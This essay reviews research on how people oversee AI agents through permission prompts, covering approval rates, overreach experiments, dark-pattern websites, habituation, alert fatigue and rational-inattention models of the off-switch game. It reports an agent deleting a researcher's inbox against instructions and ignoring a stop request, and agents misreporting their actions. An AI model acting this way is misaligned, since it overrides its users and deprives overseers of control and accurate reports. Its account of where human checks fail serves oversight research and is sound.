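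Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a sign that a failure briefly renews scrutiny and that a single success may undo it, but they call the evidence suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure.

Another reason for caution is that participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If a failure made people more watchful only for a while, the rate should have fallen back to around 40%. A fall to 9% would mean that one correct task left people much less watchful than if they had seen no failure at all. Chance or the mix of tasks seems at least as likely an explanation, although the difference survived a rough adjustment for task difficulty.

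### Reading without understanding

Programmers often misjudge a single line of code even when judging it is their whole task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion described its function correctly. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

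In the terms used for permission prompts, the catch rate was 49% and the false-refusal rate was 26%. Half of the assertions were wrong, each person judged only ten, and the survey included attention checks, so boredom and expecting items to be harmless can explain little of the error. Most of it must have come from failing to understand the code. The catch rate is still more than three times that of Anthropic's testers, which again suggests that many of those testers hardly looked, although judging an assertion is very different from judging a shell command.

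Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether plain-English explanations help. Overall they did not, and poor explanations made people more confident than having no explanation. Many permission prompts also pair a command with a short description. A user who cannot follow the command may rely on the description, and would then be unlikely to notice if it were wrong.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

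Programmers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, and the difference is too small to count as evidence that careful code reviewers are more careful with prompts. Success in a code-review experiment is therefore a poor predictor of how someone will answer a permission prompt.

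Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

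Developers who inspect the exact changes to the code, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands, or access to passwords and sensitive files, without a close look. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they do not show that inspecting changes makes anyone more careful. The survey also found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom compensate by reviewing the remaining requests more closely. In most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, these developers approved more of those requests without close review.

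## Do people supervising browser and personal agents do better?

In experiments, people supervising agents that browse, shop and send messages have caught roughly half of the problems researchers presented, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Some of the difference comes from the task, since a request to buy an airport lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. Much of it probably comes from how researchers set up the experiments.

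### Watching, confirming and taking over

A browser agent uses web pages much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. The user watches a live picture of its browser next to a written log of its steps. The agent takes most steps without asking for approval. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's Operator, which later became part of ChatGPT's agent, paused for confirmation before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Users could also press a "Take Over" button to control the agent's browser themselves.

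Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that adds an earlier checkpoint by letting users edit its plan before it starts. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the person who confirms an action doesn't have to be watching the agent. The agent can email a reviewer a link to its current activity, and the reviewer types Yes or No before a deadline.

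These checks work only if the software enforces them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

Between prompts, users have to notice problems on their own, which beginners find hard. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use Operator and a similar agent, Manus, for the first time. Some wanted to follow the log but found that it moved too quickly. Operator generally froze without a message when it ran into an error, and many users did not realise that anything had failed. Some also misunderstood the takeover button. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, they thought it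 was handing back the whole task.

People who do take over are mostly steering the agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks on live websites with a browser agent. People carried out an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps on assigned tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on tasks they chose themselves. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to get past menus the agent could not operate, or to add a preference they thought of only when they saw the agent go against it. Some people hardly ever intervened, some kept passing control back and forth, and others stepped in late and finished the task themselves.

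### An assistant that does more than the user requested

Yan tested permission prompts directly, on 113 US adults who work outside the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finalizing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the tasks required and seven that overreached. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including the amount, recipient or data involved. A session took about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts.

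Participants used one of three permission designs:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had automatic pre-screening. A language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

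| | Approval of every action | Automatic pre-screening | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who were asked to approve every action clearly read at least some of the prompts. They refused 59.6% of overreaching actions but only about 6% of the actions the tasks required, whereas someone clicking by reflex would refuse both at the same rate. Overall, they approved about 73% of prompts, while Claude Code users approved 97%.

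Pre-screening gave people fewer prompts to answer, but there was no sign that it made them more discerning. Participants were told that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, so each prompt was a mild warning. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group asked about every action, perhaps because the easy cases had been removed. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, and the small difference between the two groups' blocking rates could be due to chance.

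The 35 people who wrote rules mostly used them to put off the decision, setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" in all four categories. This was often sensible, because a single spending rule covered both the $35 airport ride that the user had requested and the $25 lounge pass that they had not. For private information, "never" would have been the right rule, since every action in that category that day was overreach. People could not have known this when they wrote their rules, and only ten chose it.

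When the "ask" rules produced prompts, participants approved most of the overreach. The table gives the share of prompts they approved for each action.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic pre-screening | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
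| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants in the rules group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. The other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Fewer prompts therefore came with more approval of overreach, but the number of prompts is a poor explanation, because the pre-screening group saw the fewest and its approval rate was much closer to that of the people who saw all 18. Selection does not fully explain the difference either. "Never" rules removed some actions that people would have refused at a prompt, but even with those counted as refusals, 60% of overreach went through in the rules group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every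 action. Perhaps having just written the rules made people feel they had dealt with the risk. Yan did not test this, and participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs.

The gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything is fairly well supported. Yan estimates it at 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but the gap is 25 points without them. The difference from pre-screening is less certain and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

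Yan counts an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, whether or not the participant liked the idea, so overreach in this study is not necessarily harmful. Someone who would be glad to have $12 travel insurance makes no mistake by approving it. In the off-switch game, U can be positive for an action that nobody requested, and a rational overseer would then allow it.

Some approvals do look like lapses. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle eight situations, such as one where it decides to read their private messages without being asked. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts matched a situation where the participant had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these, only minutes after giving that answer. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have approved without thinking about the prompt.

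### Manipulative web pages

An agent can also do harm when a web page tricks it. Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that pushes visitors into something they might not choose, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a recording of Operator. They could pause the recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

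On average, people avoided the manipulation in 72% of the tasks they did alone and 85% of those they oversaw an agent doing. They did better when overseeing the agent on ten of the sixteen patterns and worse on two. On the other four, they avoided the manipulation 100% of the time either way.

Much of this success was due to Operator. Running by itself in an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user at the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, an overseer could have avoided most of the manipulations just by letting the video play. The five where Operator stopped to ask are a better test of the overseer.

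| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

The average across these five tasks is 54% with oversight and 33% without. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for individual tasks are rough.

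The overseers often avoided a trick without noticing it. Many ended the task at the first surprise, for instance when the agent did not scroll through the terms and conditions, and Tang and colleagues counted that as success. Participants reported noticing fewer manipulations when overseeing than when working alone. They looked at the item the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page, and 13 of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had picked it. Stopping early is safe, but it leaves tasks unfinished. Every page contained a manipulation, so the experiment could not measure how often people would have stopped the agent when nothing was wrong.

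### Better plans and clearer displays

Involving people earlier may prevent some problems, but it does not seem to make them much better at catching the rest. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on the live web under four strategies, which differed in how person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not as clearly improve people's success at correcting such actions once they were visible (the catch rate, in the terms used for permission prompts). Participants' accounts suggest one reason is that people could have the controls to intervene and still not recognize that a risky moment called for a decision.

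Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked more closely at how people notice mistakes, in three studies with 12 technology workers each. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that showed three items going into the cart when only two had.

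The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps and hides the one that went wrong. But each type of summary was tested on a different set of questions, so easier questions could account for part of the gap.

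In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with one that added the checklist to the full log. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. When participants spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the new display, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

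Confidence rose most among participants who missed an error, from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display to 4.8 with the new one. The checklist may have contributed, since it showed a green tick whenever a requirement was logged as complete, even if the log was wrong. With 12 participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

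### Why people caught more than 13.6%

Participants in these studies met problems often, as players of the scalex.dev game did. For Yan's participants who approved everything, 7 of the 18 prompts involved overreach, and with pre-screening it was 7 of 10. Half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were wrong, and all of Tang and colleagues' pages contained a trick. Someone who has just refused a bad request, such as a public post about their travels, has good reason to read the next prompt. Anthropic's testers had no such reminder because each faced only one planted command.

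The sessions were also short. Eighteen prompts is far fewer than the 50 or more at which Anthropic's testers did worst. Yan's participants spent a little over two minutes answering prompts, and supervising was their only job, whereas real users may be doing something else at the same time. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would like to leave the agent running while they worked on other things. In the last study, many checked an answer by redoing the task themselves, and several said they would not do this in everyday life.

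Plain language also helped, because anyone can understand a prompt like "Read your private messages". But a plain description helps only if it is accurate, and all of Yan's prompts described the actions truthfully. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis of users' accounts of failed delegation, includes agents that misreported what they had done. It argues that showing users a list of the agent's actions does not by itself give them effective oversight.

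Finally, Yan's participants could refuse an action, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, simply because they did not want it, without detecting any hidden danger. Some approvals were likewise correct because the participant wanted the action, so the 59.6% could understate how carefully people read. Preference hardly matters when a command is clearly dangerous. The 59.6% and the 13.6% therefore measure rather different things, and the gap between them does not show how much more attentive browser users are.

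A fairer comparison would put one plainly unwanted action among fifty ordinary ones, all described in everyday language. None of these experiments did that, and none followed people for weeks while an agent handled their own money, messages and accounts. Guo and colleagues came closest to ordinary use, with real websites and tasks that people chose themselves. But each person did only 20 tasks, and the researchers planted no harmful actions, so their records show when people stepped in but not what they missed.

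## Why do people stop reading the prompts?

Much of the evidence on ignored prompts comes from older fields, including computer security, airport screening, aviation and medicine. Psychologists in these fields have found several ways people's attention fails when most alerts are harmless. Economists offer a different explanation, that reading the prompts may not be worth the effort.

### Prompts that all look alike

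Habituation is an involuntary weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. The usual explanation is that the brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and gives it less attention if they match.

Attention to warnings can drop very quickly. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues in which activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The researchers also mixed in new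 images each day, which let them distinguish habituation from tiredness.

They then tested whether habituation changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. They told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students rejected 87% of such apps at the start and 64% at the end.

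Rarity cannot explain this fall, because 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Long sessions cannot explain it either, because students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Students may have learned that installing a risky app did them no harm, or lost interest in the study. But Vance and colleagues had randomly given some students a warning whose appearance kept changing, and those students still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end, compared with 55% among students whose warning always looked the same. Both groups had the same chance to learn that the apps were harmless, so most of that 21-point gap probably comes from habituation.

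In a closing survey, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

Permission prompts seem likely to cause habituation, because a coding agent shows the same box for a test run as for a deletion. Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In experiments described in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had habituated to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this effect.

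### Harm that hardly ever comes

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

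Harmful commands may make up much less than 1% of prompts, and any particular kind is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game whose players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity could cause misses by making people worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or by making them demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the evidence people demand, but no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated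 the effect.

Demanding more evidence before refusing a command is partly sensible. If one command in a thousand is harmful, someone who refused every odd-looking one would probably refuse mostly good ones. A high threshold becomes a mistake when missing a harmful command does far more harm than a needless refusal and the person does not allow for that.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether it was right. Users of an agent get a crude version of this feedback, because the work continues normally after nearly every approval.

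Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue instead that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and often asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare the target was did little to improve their predictions of misses. They still think rarity probably has some direct effect.

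This result does not fit well with that of Caruso and colleagues, because a wandering mind should make people worse at telling targets apart. The results may differ because Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, which tends to make the shift in threshold smaller. Which explanation is right matters for permission prompts, because a user may have good reasons for a high threshold, but nobody chooses to let their mind wander when a dangerous command appears.

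### Too many alerts

The term "alert fatigue" is well established in medicine. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, and other software reminds them about vaccinations and tests. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of such alerts, according to studies cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Overriding an alert resembles reflexively approving an agent's request, because in both cases the person dismisses the message and gets on with the work.

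Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference, so frequent interruptions, especially repeats, seem to matter more than being busy.

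These are correlations across clinicians, and those who got more reminders per visit may also have got less useful ones. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit the overload explanation.

The study also found no sign of habituation. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. But monthly averages could hide a drop within the first few exposures. The clinicians may also have habituated to the general look of reminders years earlier, in which case even a new one would have drawn little extra attention at first.

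Clinicians can override many alerts and still be reading them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had a previous record of such a drug, compared with 96%, calculated from the published counts, when there was none. Clinicians were evidently using what they knew about the patient rather than dismissing these alerts by habit, perhaps reasoning that someone who had taken the drug safely before could take it again.

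### An agent that has mostly been right

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. People then miss problems the machine does not flag, and follow it when it is wrong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no software.

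In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people handle several flight tasks at once while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low reliability, they caught about four-fifths. People who only had to watch the gauges did far better. A programmer who answers prompts while writing something else is closer to the people handling several tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees also described checking less when the AI had been doing well.

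Trust in the agent and the rarity of harmful prompts are hard to separate in practice, because an agent that is usually right also produces few harmful prompts. An experimenter could separate them by showing everyone the same mix of prompts, but telling some people that the agent is one they already trust and others that it is new.

### Attention as something people spend

The economist Christopher Sims, in work from 1998 onwards, treated attention as a scarce resource that people allocate, whereas habituation and mind wandering are failures of attention. In his theory, called rational inattention, people learn only as much before they act as seems worth the attention it takes.

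*Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) uses the standard measure of attention, which is how closely a person's actions depend on the information they are shown. The theory subtracts a penalty from the person's payoff for each bit of information they use. Someone who approves every prompt, whatever it contains, incurs no penalty, because their answers do not depend on the prompts. The usual version of the theory also leads to a formula for people's choices that is close to the Boltzmann one. In this version, only the size of the stakes relative to the penalty matters, so adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect, as Csaba (2021) explains in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*.

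One test of the theory is whether people are more attentive when they have more to gain. In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, people looked at 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer raised their chance of winning a cash prize by between 5 and 95 percentage points. Caplin, Martin and colleagues reanalysed the results in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025). Their figures imply that people were right 67% of the time for the smallest reward and 75% for the largest. People had therefore held back effort when the reward was small, which conflicts with the idea that their attention has a fixed limit. Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern when people had to identify the most common shape or count balls, but not when they had to judge an angle.

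A reward 19 times as large raised accuracy by only eight percentage points. Higher stakes also seem to prevent only some of the misses that rarity causes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards helped people spot rare targets, but that rarity had the stronger influence. Kunar and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancers in breast X-rays after reading about the task's medical importance, but that signing a pledge to do their best made no difference in that task.

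A permission prompt is also a harder case than the laboratory tasks. Dean and Neligh's participants knew the reward before they decided how hard to look, but an agent's user finds out what is at stake by reading the prompt. The user must therefore decide whether to read it from what such prompts usually contain.

### When does reading pay?

Reading a prompt is worth the time if

chance of harm × catch rate gained by reading × loss averted > cost of the time

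Suppose a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour and each prompt takes 10 seconds to read, about what participants in Yan's study spent. Reading a thousand prompts then takes 2.8 hours and costs $167. Suppose also that one prompt in a thousand is for a harmful command, and that reading raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points. Reading is then worth the time only if a harmful command would cost more than $333 on average, or about five and a half hours of work.

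The interruption may take more time than the reading, because the programmer has to find their place again. The table shows how large the average loss must be for reading to be worthwhile if the reading and the interruption together take either 10 seconds or a minute.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | 10 seconds per prompt | 1 minute per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $33 | $200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $333 | $2,000 |
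| 1 in 10,000 | $3,333 | $20,000 |

Nobody has published what share of a coding agent's prompts are harmful, and the answer depends heavily on that share. For a programmer whose work is backed up and whose agent rarely makes mistakes, the lower rows of the table are plausible, and reading every prompt would waste time. For someone whose agent can reach a company's live database, the loss from a single mistake could exceed every figure in the table.

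Whether reading is worth the time also depends on the prompt. Suppose a tenth of prompts mention deleting, uploading or passwords, a quick glance is enough to pick them out, and they contain 80% of the harmful commands. Reading one of them is worth the time if the average loss is above $42, while for the other prompts the threshold is $1,500. Many of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they already read selectively in roughly this way. But if the prompt leaves out the facts that matter, as in the report.csv case, reading it adds almost nothing to the catch rate and isn't worth even 10 seconds.

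Users can easily misjudge the average loss from their own experience. If 99 in 100 harmful commands cost $20 each and the last costs $100,000, the average loss is about $1,020. With one harmful prompt in a thousand, spending 10 seconds reading every prompt would then be worth the time. But someone who answers 100 prompts a day would meet the expensive one only about once in four years of work, and until then their experience would suggest that skipping the prompts was safe.

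### Herley's defence of the careless user

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar calculation for security advice in general in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that users who ignore such advice are often rational, because the effort of following it would outweigh their losses from attacks. His best-known example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing, in which a fake site steals passwords. If users spent even a minute a day on this, he estimated, the value of their time would be about 100 times all losses from phishing. He also argued that almost all warnings about a website's security certificate were false alarms. In his view, experts give too much advice because they treat users' time as if it had no value.

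The argument applies well to an agent that asks for approval of every test run. The agent's designer gains some protection, and perhaps someone to blame, while each interruption takes the user's time and attention.

Herley's argument is weaker as a defence of approving everything. He compared costs and losses across the whole population, but an agent's user often knows that a particular project or command is riskier than average. Banks also refund many victims of fraud, while a programmer who loses a folder with no backup has no similar remedy. And the argument is about advice that users consider and reject, so it doesn't apply to someone who meant to read a prompt and didn't.

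### Is the inattentive user irrational?

Some users skip prompts because reading them isn't worth the time. For instance, a programmer whose agent runs in a disposable container loses little if a command goes wrong. The human in the off-switch game knows U without any effort, but this programmer would have to spend time working it out, and sensibly chooses not to.

Others skip prompts because someone else would bear the loss. Suppose a harmful command costs $1,000 on average, but only $200 of this falls on the user and the rest on customers whose data leaks. The user's share is below the $333 break-even point, so they do better to skip the prompt, although the user and customers together would do better if the user read it. The user is ignoring losses to others, much as Herley complained that experts ignore burdens on users. Such a user may be rational, but their approval is poor evidence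 that the action is good for anyone else. The off-switch game leaves this problem out because it has only one human, and U is the value to that person.

The remaining skipped prompts are lapses, in which people fail to read something they would have wanted to read. Some students in Vance and colleagues' field experiment probably lapsed in this way, since they remained worried about risky permissions but installed the apps anyway. So did some of Yan's participants, who approved actions minutes after saying that an assistant should never take them.

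Skipping a prompt can be called a lapse if the user, knowing the odds and the time involved but not the outcome, would have chosen to read prompts of that kind. Regret after an accident is not enough to show this, because a user who sensibly skipped 10,000 harmless prompts will still be sorry when approving the next one deletes a folder.

Experiments could separate these explanations. If people weigh the effort of reading a prompt against what they could lose, they should catch more harmful commands when they have more at stake, provided they know the stakes before reading. Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which hints at this. Researchers could also hold the total loss constant and vary who bears it, for instance by having the agent work on either the participant's files or a colleague's. If people caught fewer harmful commands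 when the files were a colleague's, they would be skipping prompts partly because someone else bears the loss.

Lapses should respond to changes that don't affect whether a prompt is worth reading. A new colour or layout doesn't make a command more dangerous, so if it leads people to catch more harmful ones, they were probably not skipping prompts by choice. Researchers could also show users the odds in advance, ask which kinds of prompt they would want to read, and offer them a setting that forces a short pause before they can approve those. Users who accept the pause but still try to click through are falling short of their own standard, while those who decline it after seeing the odds have probably decided that reading isn't worth the time.

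## Can a Boltzmann-rational model describe a user who approves almost everything?

A user who approves 97% of permission prompts could be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their errors are random and become rarer as more is at stake. If every command were harmless and worth about 3.5β to the user, the model would predict that approval rate. The model is much harder to reconcile with the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

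### The one-half limit

Suppose running a command is worse for the user than blocking it, so that U is negative. Then exp(−U/β) is greater than 1, and the chance of approval, 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), is less than 50% for every β. Noisier users, who have a higher β, approve the command more often, but their approval rate only approaches 50%.

Differences between people don't change this. If everyone in a group approves harmful commands less than half the time, so does the group as a whole, however much its members differ in β or the commands differ in harm. But Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, which is too far above half to be due to chance.

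The model fails because it treats carelessness as random choice, while careless users of a coding agent approve by default. Even the most careless Boltzmann-rational person approves a command only half the time. If 13.6% of testers read the prompt and refused while the rest approved whatever appeared, the group would match the observed rate exactly, but no value of β describes someone who always approves harmful commands.

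The Boltzmann curve is also symmetrical. A person who wrongly refuses 3% of commands with a given benefit should wrongly approve 3% of commands that do equal harm, and fewer if the harm is greater. The testers approved dangerous commands at nearly 30 times that rate.

Results from several other experiments are within the limit. People let through less than half of the overreach when Yan asked them to approve every action, less than half of the threats in the scalex.dev game, and less than half of the risky apps in the app-store experiment. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, which is too close to half to be evidence against the model. People met problems often in all these experiments. The Boltzmann model fails clearly only for the testers, who had no reason to expect the one dangerous command they saw. Ordinary users are probably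 more like those testers than like the people in the other experiments.

### Could approving have been worth it to the testers?

The limit applies only if running the command was worse for the testers than blocking it. If they cared more about finishing the task than about a test machine, U was positive for them and approving was not a mistake.

This is a good objection to using the 86.4% as proof that people are irrational, but it is less convincing as an account of ordinary users, who have files to lose. If approving a prompt gives the user an extra benefit b, such as getting back to work sooner, the Boltzmann curve applies to U + b. Assuming the routine command is worth very little, b has to be about 2.1 times the damage the dangerous command does to get 97% approval for routine commands and 86.4% for dangerous ones. Someone who stood to lose a day's work would have to value a quick click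 at more than two days' work. For the 95% approval rate testers reached after 50 or more prompts, b would have to be 6.5 times the damage.

The extra term b also makes the user's answers less useful to the agent, because an approval now shows only that U + b is probably positive. If b is a real benefit to the user, it belongs in U, and the approvals were correct. If b is only an urge to dismiss the box, the user is no longer choosing by U, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume they are.

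### Could the model apply to perceived value?

Perhaps people choose Boltzmann-rationally, but based on what they think the command will do. Approval prompts usually show the command but not its effect on the user's files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, so a user can easily mistake a harmful command for a useful one. Under this explanation, the testers behaved as though the dangerous command were worth about +1.85β, the value at which the curve reaches 86.4%.

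This explanation can fit any data, because some perceived value will reproduce whatever share of people approve a command. To make a prediction, the model would need a separate account of how people form their beliefs, which the original version lacks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person can follow the Boltzmann policy exactly only if they estimate the value of each action perfectly.

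The robot in the off-switch game asks the user in order to learn about U, the action's value to the user. Asking is less useful when the answer depends on the user's belief about U, because that belief may be wrong and the robot may already have better information. If the user thinks that a harmful script is a routine installation, the robot can infer from their approval only that the script looks routine to them.

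Testers who mistook a clearly dangerous command for a harmless one probably barely glanced at it and relied on what prompts usually contain. A better model would therefore include the user's expectations before reading and the effort of reading.

### A formula that includes attention

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives such a model from the theory of rational inattention. In it, paying attention reduces a person's payoff by λ times the amount of information they use. That amount is roughly proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask.

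For a permission prompt, the options are to allow the command, which is worth U, and to block it, which is worth 0. Let p be the share of all prompts that the user approves. The formula then becomes:

log-odds of allowing a command worth U = log-odds of p + U/λ

(The log-odds of a probability x is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). It is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.)

The formula comes from weighing the benefit of a better answer against the attention it takes. If the user approves commands of value U slightly more often, their payoff rises in proportion to U. But the more their approval rate for those commands differs from their overall rate p, the more attention they need to tell commands apart. At the best approval rate, the gain from a slight increase just offsets the extra attention, and the log-odds of approving those commands minus the log-odds of p equals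 U/λ.

The user's expectations enter through p. If most prompts are harmless, a sensible user approves most of them, so even a harmful command starts with a high chance of approval. Reading the command lowers that chance by an amount that depends on the harm and on how much effort attention takes. When p is one half, its log-odds are zero and the formula reduces to the Boltzmann curve, with λ in place of β. Matějka and McKay prove that this happens whenever the options look alike beforehand, but "allow" and "block" don't look alike to a user who has approved thousands of harmless commands.

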